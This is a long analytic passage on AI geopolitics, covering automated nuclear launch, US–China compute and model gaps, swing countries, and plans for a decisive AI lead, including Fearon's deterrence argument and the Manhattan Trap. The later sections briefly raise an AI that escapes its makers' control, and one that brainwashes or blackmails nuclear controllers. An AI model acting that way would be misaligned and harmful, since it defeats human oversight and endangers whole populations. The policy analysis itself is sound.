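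Having more great powers in nuclear arms than in AI might restrain the leaders in AI. A Russian government that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons would be too dangerous to attack or overthrow, however good American or Chinese AI became. The United States and China would also have reason to keep Russia in negotiations over nuclear risks, even if they could settle questions about AI between themselves.

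Nuclear weapons protect a country only from the gravest threats. If an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down a country's banks for a week, its threat to respond with nuclear weapons would be hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite the destruction of both countries. The same threat would be much more believable after an attack on the country's nuclear command system. An AI leader might therefore put a great deal of pressure on a nuclear-armed laggard, as long as it didn't make the laggard fear for its survival, though neither side would know exactly how much pressure would do that.

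The laggard's restraint also requires its nuclear arsenal to stay secure. If it thinks its rivals' AI will soon make the arsenal vulnerable, it has a reason to look for substitutes. States have relied on nuclear weapons to make up for other weaknesses before. NATO did so in the Cold War because the Soviet army in Europe was larger than its own. In 1993, after its conventional forces had decayed, Russia dropped the Soviet promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

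The riskiest substitute is automated launch. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, although several governments have promised to keep people in control. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. By most published accounts, it was meant to work after a nuclear attack had cut contact with the leadership. Officers in a bunker would still have taken the last step, so the system is a precedent for automating much of the process but not necessarily the final decision.

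A dead hand could even make a crisis safer, because leaders who are sure of retaliation have less reason to act on a warning. A system that launched when an AI detected an incoming attack would make a crisis more dangerous by removing the minutes in which a person might recognise a false alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. A state that feared an AI-assisted first strike might still prefer the faster system, because it would doubt that its commanders would survive long enough to give an order.

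Suppose automated launch cut the yearly chance of a nuclear attack on the country from 0.2% to 0.1%. It would then make nuclear war less likely only if the chance of an accidental launch was below 0.1% a year. To be 95% confident of that from experience alone, the government would need about 3,000 years of operation without an accidental launch. Engineers could run millions of simulated alarms, but only of situations they had thought of, and a rival might be using AI to look for others. Rendall and colleagues note that opponents can manipulate today's frontier systems, and that AI short of superintelligence may overlook things that people grasp intuitively.

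A state that lags in AI has safer ways to protect its deterrent than automated launch. It can move more warheads onto submarines and mobile launchers, build backup communication links that do not rely on computer networks, and authorize several officials in different places to order retaliation jointly if the leadership is killed. Most of these measures take years and cost more than software, so they would appeal most to a government that expected its rivals' AI to improve slowly. For a government that expected to lose its ability to retaliate within months, automated launch might be one of the few options it could have ready in time.

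## The United States and China in AI in 2026

Segal's claim that the AI world is bipolar rests partly on countries' shares of GPU cluster performance, the combined computing power of the large groups of chips that train and run AI models. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world total and China 15%. China thus had about 20% of the leader's compute, just inside the 17–45% range that Lind found for the GDP of past great powers. All the other countries together had 10%, so none of them could have had more than about 13% of the American amount.

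There were two AI powers in 2025 by this test. In newer figures, China is further behind in compute, but its best models are only a few months behind the American ones.

### Compute

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and hardware, has since traced the chips through customs and production records. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. China's share is 14% of the American share, which is below Lind's range. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, adds that the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026 and that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. If so, the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

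The fall from 20% to 14% may not be a real decline, because the two figures come from different methods. The older shares probably came from Epoch's list of individual clusters, which covers only 10–20% of the world's cluster performance, according to the website *US vs China*. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the list's figures for China as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

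China's share also depends on whether analysts count the chips it owns, hosts or uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies. That excludes smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by then, about a third of all the compute in the country, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

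Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres, though they could lose access to them in a crisis. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented compute at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If 660,000 was a third of the compute inside China, the total there was about 2 million, so renting adds roughly 50%.

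### Why a GDP threshold may not suit compute

GDP changes slowly, so a country's share of the leader's GDP tends to last. If the leading economy grows by 3% a year, a country with 20% of its GDP has the GDP the leader had 54 years earlier. The same share of the leader's compute means a much shorter lag, because compute grows much faster. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's total has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. If American compute has grown at that rate, a country with a share *s* of it is ln(1/*s*)/ln(3.3) years behind, which is 16 months for a share of 20% and 20 months for 14%.

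The delay gets longer if growth slows. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of only about 2.5 a year since 2024. If total compute grew at that rate too, a share of 20% would mean a delay of 21 months.

A country's strength in AI may also not be proportional to its compute. Training a frontier model takes a lot of compute once, while running it for millions of users takes compute continuously. A country with a fifth of the leader's compute could put most of it into one training run and perhaps produce an equally good model, but could then run far fewer copies. Lind's threshold could therefore be too strict for developing a model and too lenient for using it across an economy or an army.

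China would find it hard to concentrate its compute like this, because its largest sites are small. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They estimated the site's power capacity by counting cooling units in satellite images, and used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. The 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, but its top is only about 12% of Colossus 2.

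Cottier and Bye think only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) counts three Chinese sites among the 60 or so largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. It would grow to 1.7 times its present size in a little over a year, about half the rate at which the world's total has been growing.

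### Chips and electricity

China lacks compute mainly because it cannot make or buy enough good chips. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much compute in 2026 as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data fast enough to keep them running. Epoch thinks the gap could grow to about 100 times by 2028 if Huawei cannot get this memory from abroad.

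Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and will get 9 times as much compute out of each gigabyte, giving it about 100 times as much compute in total. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of memory, it would roughly match Nvidia's memory but still produce only about 11% as much compute.

American export policy could change the balance in compute faster than Chinese chip production can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce itself before 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. China's weakness in compute therefore depends partly on American policy, which a later president could reverse.

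China's clearest advantage is electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast construction programme that could help China narrow the gap, including a floating platform off the southern coast with two wind turbines as tall as a 73-storey building. Cheap power partly makes up for inefficient chips, since a data centre can run more of them, but it doesn't make up for a shortage of chips. For now, American data centres still use more energy than those of any other region (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*). Electricity would matter more if China solved its chip problem while American companies were still waiting for power.

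### The best models

Chinese developers' models are much better than one would expect from their compute. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures a model's lag by finding the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

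Part of this three-month lag built up after the last release, since the lag grows by a day every day between releases. It was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. China is ahead in open-weight models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed leaders.

Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind since January 2026 on its index of general capability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that they are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model in cybersecurity is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

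Published tests may also understate how far behind the followers are, since developers can prepare for questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 sets of tests and found open models four to six months behind on the public ones, but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. However, all these studies cover only open-weight models, and a Chinese company could have a better model that it has not released, though Raschka points out that an American company could too.

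A few months can be a large gap when models improve quickly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of tasks they can complete, and calculates that the best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. But a model that is behind can still do serious damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the weaknesses from security fixes that had not yet reached users, so it only had to finish each attack before the fixes arrived.

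### How China stays close with so little compute

China is about 20 months behind the United States in compute but only three to seven months behind in models. Rented and smuggled chips explain some of the difference. *Distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one, may also explain part of it. Fortune reports that American officials and companies accuse China of doing this on a large scale and that Beijing rejects the charge. Chinese researchers have also found cheaper training methods, and an advance is easier to repeat once somebody has shown that it is possible.

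If Chinese companies stay close behind American ones through their own research, they might overtake them once they have more chips. If they depend on copying, they can follow closely but will find it hard to pass, because once they catch up they will have no better models to copy.

The end of 2026 may test how much China's closeness to the United States in AI in 2025 and 2026 depended on American technology. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, describes how in November the US government and American AI companies moved simultaneously against smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and the use of American models' outputs for training. In Parekh's illustration, the American lead grows from between three and six months to nine months. If the lead grows that much, China depended heavily on American technology, but if it stays at about four months, Chinese research deserves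 more of the credit. A sudden jump in Huawei's output or a relaxation of the rules would spoil the test.

### Talent, money and customers

Talent is the hardest measure to assign to a country. Segal writes that the United States attracts the most talented AI researchers, while China trains close to half of the world's top tier. The American advantage therefore depends partly on Chinese graduates continuing to come and stay. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) cites findings that the China Initiative, an American investigation of scientists with links to China, frightened Chinese-American researchers and led some to consider leaving. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American competitors in early 2025, built its team mostly from people educated at Chinese universities.

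Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to *US vs China*, which takes its figures from Stanford. These figures overstate the American lead because they leave out Chinese state spending. But the lead is also large when measured by revenue. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

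Most American strength in AI belongs to companies. By Epoch's estimate, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A pole is a state, so it matters whether the US government can direct what these companies own. In late 2025 and early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Segal writes that the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while American forces were still using its Claude model in operations in Iran.

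China competes abroad mainly on price and openness. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on one index, at 60% of the price. China has much less hardware to sell. Huawei has shelved the worldwide launch of its AI chips because demand in China exceeds what it can make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). A foreign company that adopts a Chinese model will therefore often run it on American-designed chips.

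### Two poles, an American lead or a layered order

The table gives China's figure as a percentage of the American one for each measure that allows it.

| Measure | China as a share of the United States |
|---|---|
| Notable models released, 2024 | 38% |
| GPU cluster performance, May 2025 | 20% |
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 14% |
| AI revenue, six Chinese firms against OpenAI and Anthropic | 10% |
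| Horinger against Colossus 2, 2026 | 7% |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | 4% |
| Compute produced, Huawei against Nvidia, 2026 | under 4% |

People who see two poles put most weight on the quality of AI models. China is the only country other than the United States with models within a few months of the frontier, and it has its own chip designer, a large home market and plenty of electricity. This view also fits Lind's finding that a great power can be far weaker than the leader. But a good model is only the most visible part of a country's strength in AI, and on most other measures China has less than a sixth of what the United States has.

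On a second reading, the United States has a large lead, even though the two countries' best models perform similarly. *US vs China* reports that in March 2026 the best American and Chinese models were 2.7 percentage points apart on a popular ranking, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 points in early 2023. But if AI affects power mainly by letting countries run millions of copies of a model, a country with a seventh of its rival's compute has far less of that power, however similar the models. This reading would be wrong if research advances made compute much less important, or if a few copies of a very good model were enough to decide a conflict.

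The remaining possibility is a layered order, in which different countries hold different essential parts. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) divides the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, which is too many for any country to master. Liu and Turobov also find that a firm's home country can differ from the country where the activity takes place. Firms headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while four are located in Vietnam, including chip assembly and testing. Hosting an activity, or being home to the firm that does it, doesn't prove that a country's government controls it.

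That last point limits the layered reading. A government can use its country's part of the supply chain as leverage only if it can withhold that part and survive the reaction. Taiwan depends on the United States for arms and possibly for its defence, so it is much more likely to withhold chips from China than from America. Many other important suppliers are in countries allied with the United States. The layers therefore often add to American strength instead of creating more poles. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as vulnerable as the United States to disruptions in the supply of chips.

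In 2026, AI is best described as American-led in compute and money, and as bipolar in models. The risk of war depends most on which description each government believes. Chinese leaders can expect to keep up if they judge by models, but if they judge by chips, they may expect to fall far behind, which is the situation Copeland considers dangerous. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that a cornered China would look for leverage over the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

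### The "AI cold war"

Many writers compare the AI rivalry between the United States and China to the Cold War. In a review of 62 academic publications and a selection of policy documents that use the phrase "AI cold war", He and Heeks trace it to an October 2018 article in Wired. Writers who accept the phrase argue that most AI has both civilian and military uses, that software is harder to contain within borders than missiles are, and that both countries' armed forces are investing heavily in AI. In strategy documents, the United States has called for keeping its lead in AI, while the Chinese army has been preparing for what it calls "intelligentized warfare".

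He and Heeks find three main criticisms of the phrase. The first is that it exaggerates Chinese abilities, much as Americans once overestimated the number of Soviet bombers and missiles. In one study they review, most Chinese military experts expected the United States to keep its lead in military AI. The second is that the phrase can help technology companies and defence contractors argue for public money and against regulation. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, led a commission that warned of Chinese competition, and critics say he also pursued investments in Chinese AI.

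The third criticism is that talk of a cold war can help cause one. Each government takes the other's military programme as a reason for its own, researchers stop working together, and agreements on safety become harder to reach. This criticism holds even if China is as capable as the alarmed writers think. The second criticism is weak unless the first is right, because people with an interest in exaggerating a threat may still be right that it exists.

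He and Heeks also object that describing AI as a contest between two powers leaves out everyone else. They cite a 2021 study in which the European Union was level with China in AI-related patents held by firms, and the United States was ahead of China, the EU and the rest of the world combined. This only partly supports their objection because the figures, if they are right, show one dominant country and several smaller ones. Patents are also a poor guide to who can build a frontier model, since the EU has no developer as close to the frontier as China's. The objection is stronger as a point about what other countries do than about how powerful they are.

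Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt wrote in October 2026 about two AI empires. Whether the United States and China have empires depends on how smaller countries behave, and shares of compute don't measure that.

### Blocs and the countries between them

Smaller countries have not split into two camps. China's World AI Cooperation Organization has 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan, and one of them, Kazakhstan, also belongs to the American-led Pax Silica. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press, "We don't want this binary choice." According to the AP article, which Fortune carried, Kazakhstan has signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, to build a "data center valley", and Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion there in 2025. Kazakhstan can bargain with both sides because it has critical minerals and cheap electricity.

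Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls such places "swing countries". He thinks Beijing speaks of openness because it needs to win partners, while Washington already has a network of allies and can demand loyalty. But Kazakhstan is a rare case, and the Associated Press quotes experts who think the time for choosing freely may be running out.

American allies hedge too, though less openly. Japan and South Korea have been reluctant to fully support export controls against China, according to He and Heeks. South Korea's presidential adviser on AI wants the country to build the whole range of AI technology itself and offer it to others wary of both powers. Some Korean companies object that a state-backed national model would take money away from useful applications. Southeast Asian governments had already made different choices about Huawei's 5G equipment without taking sides, and their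 regional organisation, ASEAN, promised in 2024 to cooperate on AI with both China and the United States.

Polarisation is incomplete even inside the United States. The Record reported in November 2026 that the Republican chairs of two House committees had criticised American companies for adopting Chinese open-weight models, naming Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs want to bar these models from federal contract work. According to Mozilla, Washington had already debated and rejected a ban on open weights.

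Using a Chinese open-weight model ties a company or country to China less closely than buying Soviet weapons tied a Cold War client to Moscow, because China cannot take the model back. The United States can withhold both closed models and new chips, so it has more ways than China to force countries to choose a side. But withholding them would give those countries a stronger reason to want the Chinese alternative.

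## Plans for one country to stay far ahead in AI

In 2026 the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, but its best models are only a few months ahead. Several writers and officials want a much longer lead, because they think a dominant United States, alone or with its allies, would make the world safer than two evenly matched AI powers would.

### What the plans assume

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for staying far ahead in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. He wants the United States and its democratic allies to be about two years ahead of China when this begins, so that they could stop for six months to make a dangerous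 system safe. With a lead of only two months, they would have to rush. Once China could see that it had lost, they would offer it a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs, in exchange for accepting safety rules and limits on the technology's spread.

Aschenbrenner assumes that superintelligence will arrive quickly and turn into military strength almost at once. He also assumes that a losing China would rather sign an agreement than fight, and that American laboratories can learn to keep their secrets, though he thought in 2024 that China could steal them easily.

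In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies that would secure the chip supply chain, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority to put pressure on them. It would also offer a share of AI's benefits to more and more countries, until even its worst adversaries did better by giving up the contest. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently on top. The plan depends on the coalition holding together and on companies working closely with governments. Amodei says it also requires "extraordinarily wise decisions" about how to balance military pressure with the offer of benefits.

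Two years later, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in export controls and stopping Chinese companies from training on American models' outputs. China is already 16 to 20 months behind in compute, so the plan is in effect to make Chinese models lag by about as long. Anthropic's argument shouldn't be dismissed, but there is reason to check it, because the company sells models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones and would profit from these policies.

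The American government also wants to dominate AI. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled ahead of the others. It emphasises deregulation, construction and American technology exports more than Anthropic does.

Hal Brands, the American historian who edited *Geopolitics of AI* (2026), makes the most direct claim about stability. According to a review by Alnajar, he thinks that Cold War ideas of stability can mislead, and that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage". A year earlier, in *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China* (2025), Brands had called the American lead perilous, partly because President Trump was dismantling policies that might hold China back. If so, the stability Brands describes depends on every administration choosing to maintain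 the lead. Aschenbrenner's forecasts have also done worse on politics. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and notes that Washington loosened export controls when Aschenbrenner had expected it to tighten security.

### The military route to a sole AI power

The strongest version of these plans aims at a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as a lead big enough for "complete world domination". Aschenbrenner illustrates it with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defences, but the American-led coalition had weapons he estimates were 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks in the war, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more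 than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage, because weapons research would move so fast.

But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and a country that wanted to dominate Russia or China would have to neutralize theirs. Aschenbrenner suggests several ways to do this. Better sensors and analysis might find the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers. Millions of mouse-sized drones might slip into enemy territory and sabotage weapons. Automated factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

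*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for such a plan to work. The leader's military ability has to improve in a sudden leap, because otherwise rivals can keep up or interfere. The improvement also has to let the leader defeat nuclear retaliation. If either condition fails, the leader has better weapons than everyone else but can't dominate another nuclear power.

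### The economic route

A country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, explains how. Two economies that grow at the same steady rate stay the same size relative to each other. But if AI and robots can do nearly all work, a country can spend its output on making more of these workers, who produce enough to pay for still more. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger, so the larger of two economies grows faster and its lead widens.

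Forethought uses the formula Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's initial output, t is the time in years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times the country's output. Suppose that world output starts at 100, that one country produces 60 of it, and that the other countries trade with one another but not with the leader, so they grow like a single economy. If the leader's growth rate starts at 30% a year, the threshold above which Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* calls world economic growth explosive, then k is 0.005 and the rest of the world's growth rate starts at 20% a year.

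| Years | Leader's output | Rest of the world | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 2 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 3 | 600 | 100 | 86% |

Four months later the formula gives infinite output, so a shortage of energy, materials or time to build would have to slow the leader before then. The starting growth rate is also extraordinarily high compared with the roughly 2% a year by which output per person has grown in the richest countries since 1900. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

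The leader has to start with more than half of world output. If it started with 25%, about the American share today, and the other countries traded as a bloc, its share would fall to 10% in two years. Forethought thinks the United States might pass 50% by being first to use advanced AI. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. That estimate makes sense if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from one third to eight thirds, which gives a 73% share. Multiplying the 25% share itself by eight would give 200%, which is impossible. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

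No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Forethought considers a case in which every country's output falls to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its share of world output and, if its economy doubled every year, would soon recover. But the leader might lose more than the countries it had cut off, for example if it could no longer get Dutch chipmaking machines. It could reduce the damage by withdrawing from trade gradually.

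The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that other countries could copy the leader. AI can design a better robot, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, whose new robots would then build more robots in Germany. If copying let the rest of the world grow as fast as the leader, the leader in the table would stay at 60%. To prevent this, a government would have to block many profitable sales and make its own citizens poorer for a time. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort. It thinks the United States and its allies would most likely do this by extending their chip controls against authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might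 also make the effort.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks copying will become much harder once AI systems do the research, because no human researcher will know the secrets and no human spy can join the project. That might protect the designs, but a foreign engineer could still buy a robot and take it apart.

A country that got far ahead could try to make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured 90% of the rest would stay ahead even after others matched its technology.

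### Why Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive

A country that outgrew the world would be the only pole by any measure based on GDP, but it might not be able to control the others. James Fearon, an American political scientist, argues in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that even a country with a vast economy could not conquer a state with nuclear weapons. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 2% of China's and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The enormous American advantage in warheads, tanks and money has not even stopped North Korea's weapons programme. AI would change this only if it made possible a strike that disarmed a nuclear opponent or a nearly perfect defence against its weapons, and Fearon thinks both are unlikely.

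A disarming strike has to work the first time. The attacker must destroy or disable submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads almost simultaneously, using thousands of sensors, missiles, computer programs and people. Engineers can test the parts but not the whole operation against a real opponent. Suppose that 200 steps must all succeed and that failures are independent. If each step has a 99% chance of success, the strike has a 13% chance, and if each has a 99.9% chance, the strike has an 82% chance. A president risking several cities would want to know which figure was right. An AI could run simulations, but their results would depend on assumptions nobody had been able to check.

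The defender can also act at random. Fearon imagines a general who chooses between several plans of attack by tossing coins in private. Even a superintelligence could not predict the choice, because it would lack the detailed information it needed about each toss. Missiles that change course unpredictably create the same problem for a defence. Decoys are cheaper still, and each one makes the real weapons harder to find. Fearon draws on the work of Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from many sensors to find every real weapon may be impossible for any computer, however good.

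A state can defend its nuclear command systems against cyberattack by keeping them off outside networks (air-gapping) and giving crews randomly generated codes on paper. An attack that did disable the command system would work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* likewise finds a large gap between being the best at cyberwar and leaving an enemy defenceless.

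Even a perfect missile defence would stop only missiles. Smugglers bring large amounts of drugs into well-guarded countries, and a government could try to bring in small nuclear bombs the same way. Ukraine has smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. Russia, apparently worried about American missile defences, has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances and might wait on the seabed. Fearon notes that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

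Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength decide the winner. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival may accept more risk than a stronger opponent that cares less about the outcome. Fearon accepts that AI could help a country conquer a non-nuclear opponent, as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. It might also help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

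### Answers to Fearon

Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whatever it can really do. This applies to both sides. The country ahead in AI might wrongly think that it could disarm its rival, and take risks in a crisis that it would otherwise avoid. The rival might wrongly think that it could be disarmed, and attack data centres or put its missiles on alert. Fearon partly agrees. He doubts that any leader would calmly plan a first strike, and sees more danger in a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. He would make retaliatory forces more secure, but this calms a crisis only if both governments believe the forces are secure.

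Mistaken beliefs can also keep the peace. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might let the Americans reach AGI first because they expect to copy it and put it to better use. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

Speed is a harder problem for Fearon. He says his argument does not depend critically on when AGI arrives, but his countermeasures take time. If military technology advanced by decades within a few years, a defender could lose its deterrent before it had built a replacement. Fearon points out that the attacker would face delays too, since even a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, training and thousands of small decisions. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much AI can speed up construction. A laboratory breakthrough would leave the defender time to respond, but an automated factory that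 could double its output every few months might not.

Some of the countermeasures are alarming. Fearon suggests programming missiles before launch to need no further contact, so that an enemy can't take over their communications, but he admits that this would be dangerous. A nuclear bomb hidden in a foreign harbour to deter a war could start one if police found it. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the worst problems in such a world.

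Fearon is convincing on his main point, that no government could be confident of disarming a nuclear power that had prepared for the attempt. But this applies less to China than to Russia, because China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage.

### Leads that rivals can copy

Mark Leonard raises a different objection to the plans in a chapter of Brands's book. He expects AI to become a commodity, a product that many suppliers sell in much the same form, "erasing any first-mover advantage". Alnajar observes that the plans lose their basis if the United States cannot hold its lead, and that Brands never answers this. Brands writes in his conclusion that other countries eventually overtake first movers, but he applies the idea to America's rivals. An article from the Lowy Institute also expresses doubt that anyone will gain a decisive strategic advantage, given China's record of developing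 technology.

Chinese models are close to the frontier, which supports Leonard. They lag by three to seven months, and China would have to fall considerably further behind to give the United States even the shortest lead that Anthropic wants. Anthropic replies that closing the loopholes and stopping the copying would end this closeness. It also expects a lead in compute to grow, because companies with more chips can run more experiments, and AI systems will increasingly do the research. If it is right, Leonard's evidence comes from a period that is about to end. But a commodity only has to be good enough for its use. If a year-old model can run a factory or guide a drone well enough, the leader's extra year is worth much less.

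### The Manhattan Trap

Supporters of racing to build superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might attack its data centres or chip factories before it succeeded, hoping to keep the war limited. The United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, which contradicts the second assumption; if it could keep a huge project secret, which is implausible; or if its rivals thought they could win the race themselves, which means that the United States might lose.

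The other two dangers remain even if nobody attacks. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the country that built it, if its makers lost control. Katzke and Futerman think the advantage would be decisive only if the system improved extremely fast, which is also when control would be hardest. If its makers kept control, whoever commanded the system would have more power at home than a democracy's courts and elections could check.

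Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma rather than the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing tend to assume. Suppose, for illustration, that a government values restraint by both sides at 3, racing alone at 2, a race between both at 1 and holding back while the other races at 0. If the other side will hold back with probability *p*, the expected value of restraint is 3*p* and that of racing is 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one half, so each side will hold back if it trusts the other enough. But if racing alone is worth 4 instead of 2, racing is better however much the government trusts its rival, and the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement is therefore largely about how leaders would value winning, which depends on how likely they think the winner would be to lose control of its AI or provoke a war.

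Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, also argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the coalition strategy is against American interests. The best reply from the strategy's supporters is that China and the United States will compete anyway, and that a close race is the most dangerous kind. Aschenbrenner thinks treaties would fail, because a country that cheated for a few months could gain a decisive lead. Anthropic adds that companies in a close race feel pressure to release models before testing them properly. These are good reasons to keep an existing lead, but weaker reasons to try to make it much longer, since that might persuade China to attack or to start racing in earnest.

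If nuclear deterrence survives superintelligence, a rival has less reason to attack, but the winner of the race also gains much less, so Fearon's argument does not justify racing. A modest lead of the kind Anthropic proposes may avoid the trap because it threatens China less than a lead that could disarm China's forces.

### A test from computer security

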